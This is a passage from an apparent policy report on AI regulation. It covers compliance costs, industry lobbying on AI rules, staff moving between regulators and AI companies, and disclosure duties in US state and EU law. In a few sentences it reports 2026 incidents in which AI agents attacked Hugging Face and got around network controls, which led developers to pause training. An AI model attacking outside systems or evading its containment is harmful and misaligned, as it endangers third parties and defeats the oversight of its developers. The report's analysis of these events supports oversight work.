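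Other American claims include large numbers, but they concern different laws and would be of little help to a regulator choosing a cyber threshold. Crenshaw, of the US Chamber of Commerce, extrapolates from a forecast that Colorado's AI law will cut the state's productivity by 1% to a national loss of as many as 713,000 jobs and $53.7 billion of GDP by 2030. Colorado's law covers automated decisions such as hiring. *The Commerce Clause in the Age of AI* (Perault and Ramaswamy, 2025), written for the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, argues that many state AI bills impose out-of-state costs that far outweigh their local benefits.

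### The pauses of 2026

The most common claim about frontier safeguards is that stopping alone is not viable for any company, because its rivals will carry on. Anthropic wrote this reasoning into its own rules in February 2026, when it dropped its promise to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, the company would no longer pause without a significant lead over a competitor.

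Six months later both leading companies paused some of their work. OpenAI wrote in *Path to Astra* that, after its agents attacked Hugging Face, it stopped part of its training for two weeks and held back its largest planned run of reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) until 28 August. Anthropic wrote in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* that it had halted outside cyber evaluations and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks. In September, after another agent got around its network controls, OpenAI announced a broader pause on training, testing and running its most capable models with tools. Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, then reported that the company had shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra.

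These pauses disprove the strongest version of the claim. OpenAI began rolling out GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, less than a week after it restarted the big training run, and no rival visibly overtook it because of the two weeks it lost. A regulator can fairly assume that a leading developer can withstand a pause of a few weeks.

The August pauses are weaker evidence about the effects of a longer stop. Both companies chose how much to halt and when to resume, and they paused so close together that neither was really acting alone. Each was also responding to incidents that had already embarrassed it, so carrying on would have hurt it too. A threshold that kept a finished model off the market for six months, or one that applied to a smaller company with little revenue, might be harder to bear. The shelved release is better evidence because OpenAI gave up something it had planned to sell, but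 it has not published what that cost. Outsiders therefore know that the companies could bear the pauses, but not how much money they lost.

### Where anyone has measured

In *How much might AI legislation cost in the US?* (March 2025), Rinehart called the economic impact of American AI rules "largely unexplored". He pointed to official estimates for California's privacy rules and a federal AI reporting rule, but those were forecasts. The nearest thing to a measured cost comes from the EU's privacy law, the GDPR, which Draghi said had raised European companies' data costs by 20% relative to American ones. That is a cost of handling personal data, which has little to do with testing a model for dangerous abilities.

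In early 2025 Anthropic reported that new filters against questions about weapons added 23.7% to the computing needed to run its model and made it refuse 0.38 percentage points more of its ordinary traffic. About a year later it reported a redesigned version that added only around 1% to the computing. If the figures are right, the extra computing fell by more than nine-tenths in a year, much as the vinyl chloride case would suggest. But Anthropic was measuring its own product, and its figures leave out the engineers' time and the customers who gave up.

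No published study appears to compare the forecast cost of any frontier AI safety law with what developers later spent. Such a comparison is already possible for SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, because the companies it covers have most of a year's records. It won't be possible for the EU's high-risk rules until those duties apply.

Fraas and colleagues recommend that agencies plan such a study when they adopt a rule, because the data are hard to recover afterwards. For a capability threshold, the rule could require developers to record the staff time and computing they use for each safeguard, how much of each they were already using before the rule, and how many days the safeguard delayed a release. Officials could then check the original forecasts before next revising the threshold.

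## Industry's share of comments, consultations and lobbying on AI rules

Companies often give officials their cost estimates and test results during a consultation. In the United States, an agency generally has to publish a proposed rule and invite written comments from anyone before it settles the final text. Most of the public sees only this stage, but companies can also influence a rule before and after it.

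Suppose an agency wants to set the cyber threshold from the earlier examples. Its staff first need to know what current models can do and how to test them, so they call the developers. One developer suggests that the threshold should apply to models that "reliably" break into "well-defended" networks. Both words sound reasonable, and both raise the threshold. Outsiders can object once the proposal is published, but by then the agency has a reason to resist large changes, because a final rule that departs too far from the proposal may need a second round of comments.

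*Rulemaking in the Shade* (Wagner, Barnes and Peters, 2011) quotes a corporate official who led a nine-month effort to write a regulation based on the company's own practices. The company gave the EPA the 300-page document before the agency had really begun its own work, and the official thought it had "a tremendous impact". Early lobbying can also stop a rule from being proposed. *Ex Parte* (Yackee, 2014) calls these two tactics agenda building and agenda blocking. If developers persuaded an agency at this stage not to propose a capability threshold, counts of public comments would not capture their influence.

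After the comments close, a White House office called OIRA reviews the most important rules and meets outside groups on request. The Center for Progressive Reform's *New research affirms that corporate interest lobbying at OIRA holds sway* summarises a study that compared records of these meetings with changes made during review. More lobbying was associated with more extensive changes, and business groups typically wanted weaker protections. The center is an advocacy group that favours stronger rules. The correlation also doesn't prove that the meetings caused the changes, because the most contested rules probably attract more of both.

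Companies can also sue over a finished rule and then settle with the agency in private. Wagner and colleagues describe an EPA rule on wood preserving that drew comments from 267 individuals and groups, only three of which went to court. Greenpeace and the Environmental Defense Fund had won changes during the consultation but did not join the lawsuit, and the litigation undercut those changes.

### Two studies of American rules

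Yackee and Yackee (2006), in *A Bias Towards Business?*, examined more than 30 rules and almost 1,700 comments from 1994 to 2001. They found that business comments influenced the content of final rules, while other comments did not. Business influence also grew with businesses' share of the comments. According to Wagner and colleagues, businesses filed over 57% of the comments on these rules and public-interest groups filed 6%. The rules attracted little public attention, with about 42 comments each, so the result may not apply to a capability threshold that makes the news.

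Wagner and colleagues followed 90 EPA rules on toxic air pollution through the whole rulemaking process. They chose the EPA partly because people generally regard it as resistant to gifts, cosy relationships and job offers, so any tilt towards industry was more likely to come from the procedure. Law students coded the agency's logs of contacts with outside groups and its own account of the main comments and its responses.

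The EPA had an average of 178 contacts with outside groups per rule before it published a proposal. Industry accounted for 84 informal contacts, such as meetings, calls and letters, and 86 written exchanges that followed formal requests for information. State regulators had nine contacts and public-interest groups 0.7. At the comment stage, industry filed 81% of the comments and public-interest groups 4%, and more than half of the rules received no comments from public-interest groups.

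Commenters raised an average of 22 significant issues per rule, and the EPA made changes in response to 13 of them. Of these changes, 83% weakened the rule. The agency rejected about a third of the requests to weaken a rule and more than half of the requests to strengthen one.

These figures measure participation better than influence. The EPA rarely named commenters in its account, so the researchers assumed that every weakening change came from industry. They could not reliably separate large changes from small ones. The coders also disagreed considerably about some categories; their agreement score for changes that strengthened a rule was only 0.36, where 1 is perfect agreement. Weakening changes increased with the number of industry comments, but also with the number of public-interest comments, because contested rules attract more comments from all sides and more changes. Wagner and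 colleagues also suggested that the EPA may propose stricter rules than it wants because it expects to have to weaken them.

About half of industry's early contacts began with the EPA asking for information, which it needed because the law required it to base its limits on the best-performing plants. An AI agency would have to ask developers for information in the same way. An agency can therefore have many contacts with industry and still be doing its job, but an average of less than one contact per rule with anyone representing the public is harder to defend.

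### Who comments on AI rules

When the Trump administration asked for comments on its planned AI Action Plan in early 2025, the American public submitted more than 10,000 (White House, 2025). In *The People Have Spoken*, Carvão, Yashiro and Jeloka (2025) used a language model to sort them by type of author, after a second model agreed with it about 99% of the time on an initial set. They counted 16 comments from "Big Tech", a group that included OpenAI and Anthropic, 249 from smaller technology companies and venture capital firms, and 9,318 from "civil society". The model discarded another 485 as vague, unserious or off-topic.

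Technology companies and their investors thus sent less than 3% of the comments. But "civil society" in this count includes private individuals, banks such as JPMorgan Chase and every trade association, including the US Chamber of Commerce, so industry's true share was higher. The 16 large companies also wanted different things. OpenAI, Google and Meta wanted federal law to override state AI laws, while Anthropic wanted the government to require safety tests if there was evidence that models posed critical national security risks.

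*AI in every home*, an analysis by the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, counted about 755 comments from organisations of all kinds. More than 9,000 individuals also commented, nearly all of them worried about AI developers' use of copyrighted work. The final plan did not mention copyright. It promised energy for data centres, training for workers and collaboration with companies, all of which many organisations had requested.

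The administration may simply have picked out the comments that suited it, so the plan does not necessarily mean that industry won and the public lost. The president had ordered officials to remove barriers to AI before anyone commented. The plan left out limits on high-risk uses that many organisations had also wanted, and it gave a high priority to fighting "woke AI", which few of the organisations had mentioned.

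*Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) provides a much broader count, starting with 13,698 comments on 40 federal AI consultations that had led to some government response. It excluded submissions shorter than two pages, most of them from individuals, along with supplementary attachments and near-identical letters from mass campaigns. Businesses wrote 709 of the remaining 2,664 comments, more than any other group. Those 709 are 27% of the filtered comments but about 5% of the original total, so the choice of which comments to count can multiply the business share by five.

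*Lost in Translation* (2025) compared AI consultations in three countries and found that the mix of respondents varied with how each government sought them out. A working group that asked experts for feedback on a published draft of *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) got a far more even mix than the open federal request had.

| Consultation | Who counted | Comments | From industry |
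|---|---|---|---|
| US AI Action Plan, 2025 | Carvão and colleagues | 10,068 | 265 from technology companies and investors (2.6%) |
| 40 federal AI consultations | Tran and colleagues | 2,664 after filtering | 709 from businesses (27%) |
| Australian consultation on AI | *Lost in Translation* | About 450 | 106 from firms (24%) |
| Draft California report, 2025 | The working group itself | More than 60 | At least 25% |

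Tran and colleagues counted only federal consultations, so their figures don't cover participation in California or New York in 2026. They could not test whether the comments had any effect because many of the federal proposals they studied have not led to a rule.

The wording of a consultation question can also favour one side. In autumn 2025 the White House asked which AI rules it should cut. Axios' *White House fields feedback on AI red tape* (2025) reported that it received hundreds of comments and that the industry fully embraced the exercise. A consultation like this will collect plenty of evidence about the burdens of rules but very little about where to set a capability threshold.

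### Why the share of comments is a weak measure

Suppose 5,000 people send an agency the same letter demanding a strict cyber threshold, while the agency's staff are trying to decide whether testers should give a model ten attempts at each attack or a hundred. Twelve other submissions discuss the number of attempts, and developers wrote eight of them. Industry has then written 0.16% of all the comments but two-thirds of those useful for this decision.

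Research on other rules suggests that officials give more weight to technical evidence than to the number of comments. Tran and colleagues cite a study that found mass campaigns had little measurable influence on final rules, and a survey of 115 former EPA regulators, who valued comments that contained data and technical recommendations. *Policy Influence*, a study of public pressure campaigns, found that public-interest coalitions run most of these campaigns, but members of Congress side disproportionately with business-led coalitions.

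Tran and colleagues tested whether companies supplied more of the technical evidence on AI and found the opposite. Among comments of equal length, those from universities and civil society groups cited more than twice as many sources as those from businesses, and universities cited about eight times as many research articles. Thirty-eight commenters of several types accounted for more than half of the citations to a commenter's own work. The researchers found little support for the idea that industry can capture regulators through the information in public comments alone.

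This is good evidence that companies have not been overwhelming federal agencies with references. It is weaker evidence about their information advantage, because a citation points to something already published. When a developer writes that its filter blocks 2% of honest requests, or that a new test would delay a release by a month, it may have only its own records to cite. A count of citations misses such claims, which matter most for a threshold. Companies may also save their most persuasive material for meetings.

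### The EU's Code of Practice

The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice is a voluntary document that shows developers how to meet the EU AI Act's duties on safety, transparency and copyright. The European Commission describes it as the work of independent experts in a process open to many interests (*The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*). Euronews (2025) reported that thirteen experts began drafting it in September 2024 and that some 1,000 participants could give feedback.

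Corporate Europe Observatory's *Coded for Privileged Access*, published in April 2025, disputes that the process was balanced. The organisation campaigns against corporate lobbying, and it investigated the process with a German group, LobbyControl, using lobby papers and interviews with insiders, some of them anonymous. The investigation found that roughly 30 companies that build general-purpose models, about half of them American, had their own workshops with the experts who chaired the drafting groups, while some 350 other organisations did not. Insiders said that the organisers had promised to circulate minutes of these workshops but never did.

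The other organisations attended larger meetings, where they could not unmute themselves or post comments. They had to submit questions beforehand, and officials normally considered the ten with the most votes. Civil society groups got their own workshop only after the third draft, when, according to one participant, officials told them that only minor changes were still possible. Google also complained, telling the Commission in January 2025 that other participants heavily outweighed the model developers. Other participants did outnumber the developers, but the difference in access is another reason not to rely on head counts.

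The best evidence that lobbying changed the text concerns discrimination. Google and Microsoft argued, in identical wording, that developers should not have to treat "large-scale, illegal discrimination" as one of the main risks to assess. The third draft moved it to a list of risks that developers need only consider under certain conditions. The companies got the change they wanted, which partly meets Carpenter's standard for capture. But their request may not have caused it, since the drafters may have had their own reasons for keeping the main list short.

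The Code is less worrying for capability thresholds. A source at an AI governance non-profit told the investigators that the industry had pushed back against external evaluation and risk mitigation, but that this was nothing compared with its resistance on copyright. The drafters were also in a weaker position than a regulator setting a mandatory threshold, because the Code was voluntary and needed developers' signatures. Meta's top lobbyist had said that the company would not sign without significant changes.

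The investigators also objected to the consultants who helped the EU AI Office run the process. Google, Meta and Microsoft were paying members of one of them, CEPS, whose researchers had corrected the €31 billion estimate. A professor of public management told the investigators that such ties are not automatically a conflict of interest but could be a political problem. The consultants mostly organised meetings and summarised written input, but a busy drafter may read only the summaries.

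Chatham House's *The EU's new AI code of practice has its critics* (2025) noted that some participants praised the drafting process as inclusive but thought its speed and the technical knowledge it required kept people out. Table.Media's *GPAI Code of Conduct* (2025) reported in June that LobbyControl and Corporate Europe Observatory had taken their concerns to the European Ombudswoman, who investigates complaints against EU institutions. That month, in the opinion piece *How US Firms Are Weakening the EU AI Code of Practice*, Nemitz and Oueslati (2025) accused the Commission of giving a few leading American companies privileged access as the drafting drew to a close.

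### Lobbying

*Innovation or irrelevance*, by SOMO, a Dutch research group critical of large corporations, reports that Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta and Microsoft spent more than €35 million on influencing EU technology rules in 2025. It also reports that the technology giants now have a larger lobbying presence in Brussels than the finance, energy or chemical industries. The spending figure covers all technology rules, so it overstates what these companies spent on influencing AI rules, and it excludes OpenAI and Anthropic.

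Wei and colleagues cite a count by the campaign group Public Citizen, which found that the number of US lobbyists working on AI rose by 120% in 2023 and that industry had hired 85% of them. Such counts show how much effort companies are making, but not what they ask for or whether they get it. They may also give a lobbyist who spent one afternoon on AI the same weight as one who worked on nothing else.

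### The case for heavy industry input

An EPA official quoted by Wagner and colleagues said that without close contact with industry, the agency would write "rules that are ridiculous" because its staff would not understand what they were regulating. The same is true of AI, which is why Wei and colleagues consider some industry participation both inevitable and desirable.

Many changes that weaken a rule also improve it. For example, the change to SB 1047's shutdown duty weakened the bill but removed a requirement that nobody could have met. A study like Wagner and colleagues' would count that change as a win for industry. Jimmy Farrell of the think tank Pour Demain saw a similar trade-off in the EU's process, which gave developers direct access but also included civil society groups, although the AI Act did not require their participation.

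None of this justifies consulting only developers, or consulting them in private. Officials can ask a developer how its filters work and show the answer to an independent security specialist the same day.

### Remedies that governments have tried

Logging meetings is the easiest remedy. Researchers used OIRA's records to compare lobbying with changes to rules, and Wagner and colleagues could count early contacts only because the EPA had logged many of them, though the law didn't require it. A log usually shows who met whom, but not what they said. For a capability threshold, the agency could also publish any draft wording that a developer supplied, so that outsiders could see where terms such as "reliably" and "well-defended" came from.

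Paying public-interest groups to take part deals with the imbalance more directly. California has long done this for energy, where its Public Utilities Commission can order utilities to cover the costs of consumer groups whose work made a substantial contribution to a decision. An AI regulator could fund similar groups from a fee on frontier developers. It would have to pay them early, since a group paid only after the decision must first find the money to hire a security specialist. The regulator also should not be able to withhold payment from groups that annoy it.

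Agencies can also explain how they used the comments they received. California's working group summarised the feedback on its draft report and described the resulting changes. It had promised contributors privacy and did not say who had asked for what, so readers can't tell whether a particular change came from a developer or a university. Agencies can also discuss comments without changing a rule. Tran and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Alexander Love of 854 federal rules, in which about two-thirds of agencies' references to comments came without any change to the binding text. Love thinks that agencies acknowledge comments partly to protect themselves in court.

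The legal duty to answer comments can help the side with more lawyers, which can sue over any comment the agency ignores. An agency setting a threshold could reduce this problem by replying to issues instead of individual comments, so that twenty submissions making the same point would count for no more than one. If the issue were the number of attempts, for example, the agency would set out the strongest argument for ten and the strongest for a hundred, name who made each, and explain its choice.

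## Movement of staff between regulators, evaluators and AI companies

An official who reviews a developer's comments on a proposed threshold may have worked for that developer, or may hope to work there later. People call this movement of staff between a regulator and the industry it oversees the revolving door. It is hard to avoid in AI because many of the people who know how to elicit a model's full capabilities learned to do so at AI companies. Without them, a government lacks much of the expertise it needs to check what developers report, but they may bring the companies' views with them.

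### Two accounts of what a future job does

An official may have to decide whether a developer tried hard enough to make its model carry out cyber attacks before reporting that it was below the threshold. The same official could earn several times as much working for that developer. This could lead the official to accept a weak test to avoid annoying a future employer, or to find the flaw in the test to demonstrate a skill that the developer and its rivals would pay for. *Bridging the Expertise Gap*, Von Knebel's policy brief for the Canadian AI institute Mila, cites support for both effects. Some studies found that companies prefer to hire regulators who were tougher than average, but there is also evidence that commissioners who later took industry jobs became friendlier to industry in their final year in office.

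The best-known evidence for the second account comes from the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which polices American financial markets. In *The Revolving Door and the SEC's Enforcement Outcomes*, deHaan, Kedia and colleagues (2015) followed the careers of 336 SEC lawyers who had worked on 284 civil cases about misleading accounts between 1990 and 2007. They used case results to judge how hard the lawyers had pushed, including the share of investors' losses recovered in damages and whether the case named the chief executive. Lawyers who left for firms that defend such cases had generally obtained tougher results, but there were some signs of leniency among those based in Washington. The main result doesn't prove that the hope of a job made anyone tougher, because able lawyers probably win more cases and also get better offers.

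In *From Revolving Doors to Regulatory Capture?*, Tabakovic and Wollmann (2018) found that US patent examiners granted between a tenth and a fifth more patents to law firms that later hired them. The examiners were also somewhat lenient toward other firms they might have hoped to join, and they were most lenient in years when firms were hiring. Later inventors cited these patents less often, which suggests that they were of lower quality. Better applications might explain the higher grant rate, but not the lower quality of the patents or the larger gap when firms were hiring.

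Lucca, Seru and Trebbi (2014) studied bank regulators' CVs and found that more regulators left for the private sector when enforcement was intense. They thought "schooling" explained this better than a simple trade of leniency for jobs. In the schooling explanation, regulators gain from complex rules because companies then need people who understand them. An official with this motive might favour a capability threshold so complex that companies would need former officials to interpret it.

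These results differ partly because the employers wanted different things from the people they hired. A law firm that defends companies against the SEC wants lawyers who can win, and a lawyer's record in court is public. A patent firm gains directly each time an examiner approves an application, and an examiner's skill is much harder to judge. Government work on AI models includes both kinds of task. A tester who gets past a company's misuse filters has shown a skill the company needs, so the hope of a job there should encourage rigorous testing. An official who decides where to set the threshold, or whether the developer's evidence is good enough, is more like the patent examiner.

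Studies of AI officials are unlikely to settle whether evaluators are more lenient with future employers. If an evaluator accepted 70% of below-threshold findings in general but 82% of those from a future employer, a gap about the size of the one in the patent study, a researcher would need around 200 decisions of each kind to detect it reliably. A government testing centre might make a dozen a year. The rules therefore have to work without proof that anyone has been lenient with a company.

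### From government to the companies

Elizabeth Kelly, the first director of the US AI Safety Institute (now CAISI), oversaw its agreements to test OpenAI's and Anthropic's models before release. She left in February 2025, soon after the change of president (Insurance Journal, 2025), and then joined Anthropic, according to The Daily Beast's *Biden Staffers Find Powerful New Home to Keep Up Fight Against Trump*. The agreements seem an unlikely way to court a future employer, though the sequence looks bad. They were voluntary and gave the government access it could not have demanded, and Anthropic's main rival signed one too.

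Dean Ball's case involves policy more than testing. He was a senior AI adviser at the White House and a main author of the 2025 AI Action Plan. He then moved to the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, and joined OpenAI less than a year after leaving the White House. The Next Web (2026) reported that he would start on 6 July and work under the chief strategy officer. Axios' *AI scholar Dean Ball says he's heading to OpenAI* (2026) describes his job as shaping the company's frontier AI policy and internal governance, and calls him a vocal critic of both the industry and the government. A record of criticism makes a deal with a future employer less likely, but it doesn't rule out an interest in pleasing one.

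Companies may hire people like Ball for their judgement or for their contacts. *Revolving Door Lobbyists* (Blanes i Vidal, Draca and Fons-Rosen, 2012), a study of American lobbyists, suggests that contacts are worth a lot. When a senator left office, lobbyists who had once worked for that senator lost an average of 24% of their revenue, although they presumably knew as much about policy as before. A former official who still has friends in the White House can tell a developer which threshold the staff are considering, weeks before the public finds out.

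Chris Liddell, a deputy White House chief of staff in Trump's first term, joined Anthropic's board in February 2026, five years after that term ended, according to the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic brings on policy heavyweight from Trump's first term* (2026). In Britain, Matt Clifford stepped down as chair of ARIA, a government research-funding agency, on 7 September 2026 and joined Anthropic, according to Financial News' *OpenAI Recruits Former U.S. AI Safety Official as Director* (2026). Former prime minister Rishi Sunak also advises the company.

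The Revolving Door Project's *What the AI Industry Gains from Hiring Former Biden Officials* (2026) counts more than 100 senior Biden officials who have gone to the AI industry, including 22 at OpenAI, 14 at Anthropic and nine at Meta. The group campaigns against such moves. Its list is useful for finding names, but it doesn't show what share of departing officials went to AI companies. Many of those it names worked on chips, defence or diplomacy. The group acknowledges that some career officials may have planned to stay in government before the Trump administration pushed them out.

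These departures also leave the government with fewer people who understand the subject. Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* (June 2026) reported that Thomas Lind, head of policy for the National Cyber Director, planned to leave, and that Sriram Krishnan, a senior AI adviser, would go by the end of the month. Sacks had already left his White House job. Even if none of them favoured any company while in office, their successors would have to learn the same things, probably with the companies' help.

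### Authors of the California reports

Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former California Supreme Court justice, co-led the 2025 study that informed SB 53, which Anthropic endorsed. According to Business Standard's *Anthropic appoints Mariano-Florentino Cuellar as first global affairs chief*, he joined the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body meant to keep Anthropic to its public mission, in January 2026. He ran the Carnegie Endowment, a foreign policy think tank, until July, and became Anthropic's head of global affairs in August.

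In November, Carnegie published *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026), a long guide to putting SB 53 into practice. It addresses questions that matter a great deal to Anthropic, including which companies the law should cover and how detailed their safety frameworks should be. Cuéllar is one of the 13 writers. Another, Michael Chen, has moved to the California Office of Emergency Services, which receives companies' incident reports under SB 53. Ball, who is not an author, sat on the advisory group while still at his think tank.

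Nothing here meets Carpenter's standard for capture, which requires evidence that the industry's intent and action changed the policy. SB 53 became law before Cuéllar joined the trust, and the 2025 study had other leaders. The 2026 guide is more awkward, because for part of the year after SB 53 passed, he was both running the think tank that published the guide and helping to oversee a company that the law regulates. Readers could check whether this affected the guide by comparing its advice on the disputed questions with what Anthropic had asked for.

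### Paul Christiano

Paul Christiano has held posts on all three sides. He led alignment research, the study of how to make AI systems do what people intend, at OpenAI from 2017 to 2021. He then founded the Alignment Research Center, from which METR later split off, and served on Anthropic's trust. In April 2024 he became head of AI safety at the US AI Safety Institute (Akin Gump, *Commerce Department Announces New Leadership of US AI Safety Institute*, 2024) and gave up his place on the trust. In September 2026 he joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation, the non-profit that controls OpenAI and holds a large stake in it. He remains a senior technical adviser at CAISSI.

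Financial News reported suspicions that companies recruit such people to influence regulation. Christiano's own explanation makes him an unlikely lobbyist. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) puts the risk of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control over AI at 4% over the next year and 15% over the next three. He doesn't think the industry, including OpenAI, is on track to reduce the risk to an acceptable level. He writes that his appointment is neither an endorsement nor a criticism of OpenAI's safety practices, and that outsiders should judge developers by behaviour and results they can verify.

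Someone can believe all this and still be a problem for the regulator, because a board member learns things in confidence and owes duties to the organisation. If CAISI wanted to know whether OpenAI's safeguards had failed, one of the agency's most experienced people might know the answer but be unable to share it.

### From the companies into government

In April 2026 the Commerce Department chose Collin Burns, a former researcher at Anthropic and OpenAI, to run CAISI, but he lasted only four days. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* reports that the White House had him removed, partly out of antipathy towards Anthropic. MeriTalk's *CAISI Director Chris Fall Stepping Down* cites a Washington Post report that the White House acted once it realised he had worked there. A Commerce Department official gave a less specific explanation in The Daily Signal's *Trump Admin Changes Plan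 to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher* (2026), thanking Burns for his willingness to serve and saying that the department had decided to move in a different direction while he was still being onboarded.

A government could reasonably worry about letting a former Anthropic employee judge Anthropic's models, but officials could have kept Burns out of decisions about the company. The same administration had also accepted plenty of other industry ties. Asia Times notes that Krishnan had been a partner at the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, and that Scott Kupor, another former partner there, runs the agency that manages the federal workforce. It seems more likely that the White House objected to Anthropic in particular, with which it was already in dispute. Burns's replacement, Chris Fall, a former Energy Department official, resigned after about three months.

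The episode may also discourage other researchers from leaving AI developers for CAISI, since the White House may dismiss them because of where they worked, and the post itself may not last.

Officials who come from industry may have financial interests there as well as old loyalties. An early employee of a frontier developer may hold shares worth more than a career of government pay, and a strict threshold could make those shares less valuable. American law forbids officials to work on matters in which they have such an interest unless they get a waiver. Those who must sell their shares to comply can defer the tax on the gain. But shares in a private company can be hard to sell, so a specialist who still holds them may at first be barred from decisions the government hired them to make.

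### Ties among the evaluators

Independent evaluators are supposed to make the government less dependent on developers, but many of their staff come from the same circle as the developers' staff. Curi reported in September 2026 that critics had singled out people at METR for their ties to the companies and to effective altruism, a movement that aims to do the most good and took up AI risk early. An Anthropic employee had recently left to work at METR. One of the lead outside investigators of the Hugging Face break-in is married to Christiano. The investigation concerned OpenAI, whose foundation Christiano had just joined.

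METR answered that it takes no funding from frontier developers and that Christiano joined the board after the investigation had finished. This is a fair reply to the charge that OpenAI bought a friendly report. It is a less complete answer to concerns about the marriage, because talks about a board seat usually take longer than the time between METR publishing its findings in August and the appointment on 9 September. METR could clear this up by saying when the investigator learned of the talks. The report was also unflattering to OpenAI, which is some evidence that the tie made little difference.

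AI companies and safety officials defend such ties by arguing that the field is small and that people from frontier developers are well suited to judge what models can do. This is convincing for elicitation, since few others have spent years getting the most out of large models. It is much less convincing for the rest of the work. Judging whether a model's pathogen design would work requires a biologist, and deciding whether six teams are enough to support a conclusion requires a statistician, but neither needs to have worked at an AI company.

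Hiring businesses without personal ties to the developers would not remove the problem. Booz Allen, a defence and technology contractor, evaluates AI systems for its clients, and its head of AI told Curi that many existing evaluations focus only on performance. A contractor that wants more work from a client has a reason to please it, and that incentive outlasts a former employee's loyalty.

### Waiting periods and recusal

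Waiting periods are the usual response to the revolving door, but American restrictions are limited. Former officials are barred for life from representing others before the government on a specific case they worked on personally, and senior ones can't lobby their old agency for a year. The law doesn't stop them from taking a job with a company they regulated. The lifetime ban also generally excludes broad rules, because it covers only matters between specific parties. An official who wrote a cyber threshold could therefore go straight to a developer and advise it on how to stay just below that threshold.

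A longer ban would not have affected Liddell, who had been out of government for five years, though it might have delayed Ball. The patent study suggests that officials are lenient before they leave, so a waiting period helps only if it makes the later job less valuable and so reduces the temptation to be lenient. Von Knebel warns that such limits may also discourage talented people from joining a regulator, because they narrow future careers.

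A government could reduce that cost by paying people while they wait. If five specialists left CAISSI in a year and each received $200,000 for twelve months of leave, the bill would be $1 million, a tenth of the centre's $10 million annual allocation as reported in ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). That is a large share of the budget, but it would be trivial compared with the harm from a misplaced threshold.

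Recusal, or staying out of decisions in which one has an interest, works well for individual cases. The OpenAI Foundation states that Christiano will recuse himself from all OpenAI matters and from all model evaluations. The recusal from evaluations is necessary because an OpenAI board member who judged Anthropic's models would be judging a rival. It also means that CAISI has lost one of its best evaluators for its main job. Transformer describes CAISI's technical staff as small but among the strongest in Washington.

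Recusal works badly for capability thresholds because they apply to every developer at once, so a person with a stake in any one developer would have to stay out of the whole decision. In a field where most experts have worked for at least one developer, strict recusal could leave the decision to people who don't understand it.

### Published interests, pay and secondments

Declaring interests is easy, and *Trust but Verify* does so in part, with footnotes that give each writer's old and new employers. The footnote for Cuéllar lists Carnegie and then Anthropic, but he had also served on Anthropic's trust since January. A useful declaration would also include board seats, shares, talks about future jobs and close relatives, with dates.

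Knowing about a bias doesn't remove it, however. In the worked model, the regulator knows exactly how biased the developer is and still gets only a vague answer. Publication helps most by revealing the direction of an adviser's bias, which the model showed to be important. An adviser who fears catastrophe and one who owns shares may err in opposite directions, and Christiano could plausibly be both.

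Higher pay can narrow the gap but not close it. Mint's *Anthropic's standoff with the Pentagon shakes up AI talent race* reports that researchers with competing offers have commanded packages worth hundreds of millions of dollars. The main pay scale for American civil servants stops just short of $200,000 a year. Only a few researchers get such packages, though, and the same article describes people who left OpenAI over its Pentagon contract or moved to Anthropic for its values. Governments don't need to match the top offers to recruit people like that. UK AISI pays a special allowance for technical skill, which has let it advertise senior research posts at up to about £145,000, roughly twice the ordinary civil service salary for the grade.

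Secondments bring in experts for a fixed time. Von Knebel describes British schemes that lend private-sector specialists to government departments, a Singaporean programme that moves people in both directions, and a Canadian plan to place 50 outside leaders in the public service. He warns that a secondment can increase a regulator's dependence if the knowledge leaves with the person. A seconded engineer should therefore spend part of the time documenting how to run the tests and training permanent staff to run them.

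It also matters who employs staff while they are on loan. The Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* reports that Georgetown University kept paying Ben Buchanan's salary after he joined the Biden administration, and that the government reimbursed the university each month. The article stresses that his research centre got almost all its money from a foundation whose main funder, Dustin Moskovitz, had invested in Anthropic. Buchanan's link to Anthropic was therefore indirect, and taxpayers covered his salary. A developer that lent its own engineer to a regulator, and expected the engineer back, would have far more direct influence over that person.

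A regulator could make better use of people with company ties by dividing the work. Former and seconded employees of developers would design the attacks and run the models, where their experience is most valuable and a good result is easy to recognise. Permanent staff without ties to developers would set the pass mark beforehand and decide whether the evidence met it. This needs more people than CAISI has, and the permanent staff would have to know enough to notice when the first group had stopped testing too early.

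## Duties to disclose and powers to demand information

Staff without ties to a developer can judge its evidence only if they can obtain it. A law can require the company to publish or file certain documents, or it can let officials demand whatever information they think they need. A duty to disclose covers only what the statute specifies, while a power to demand information lets officials follow up a weak answer, provided they know enough to see that it is weak. The American state laws rely almost entirely on disclosure duties, while the EU has both.

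### What the four laws require

All three state laws cover models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations and put their main duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026. New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025 and amended in March 2026, takes effect on 1 January 2027 (Pozza, Scott and White, 2026). Illinois's SB 315 takes effect the same day, but many of its duties begin only in 2028 (Greenberg Traurig, *Illinois Enacts Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, 2026). The EU's duties on general-purpose models began in August 2025, and the AI Office gained the power to enforce them a year later.

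| | California | New York | Illinois | EU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety framework | Published | Published, "in detail" | Published from 2028 | Expected under the Code of Practice |
| Risk findings at release | Published summaries | Published summaries | Published summaries | Model report to the AI Office |
| Internal use | Summary to the state every three months | The same | The same | Covered mainly by the framework |
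| Incident reports | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours | Without undue delay |
| Registration | None | Every two years | Every year | Notice within two weeks of reaching the compute threshold |
| Whistleblower section | Yes | No | Yes | General EU directive applies |
| Power to ask for more | None in the law | Can add duties by rule | Can request the redacted audit report | Documents, information and model evaluations |

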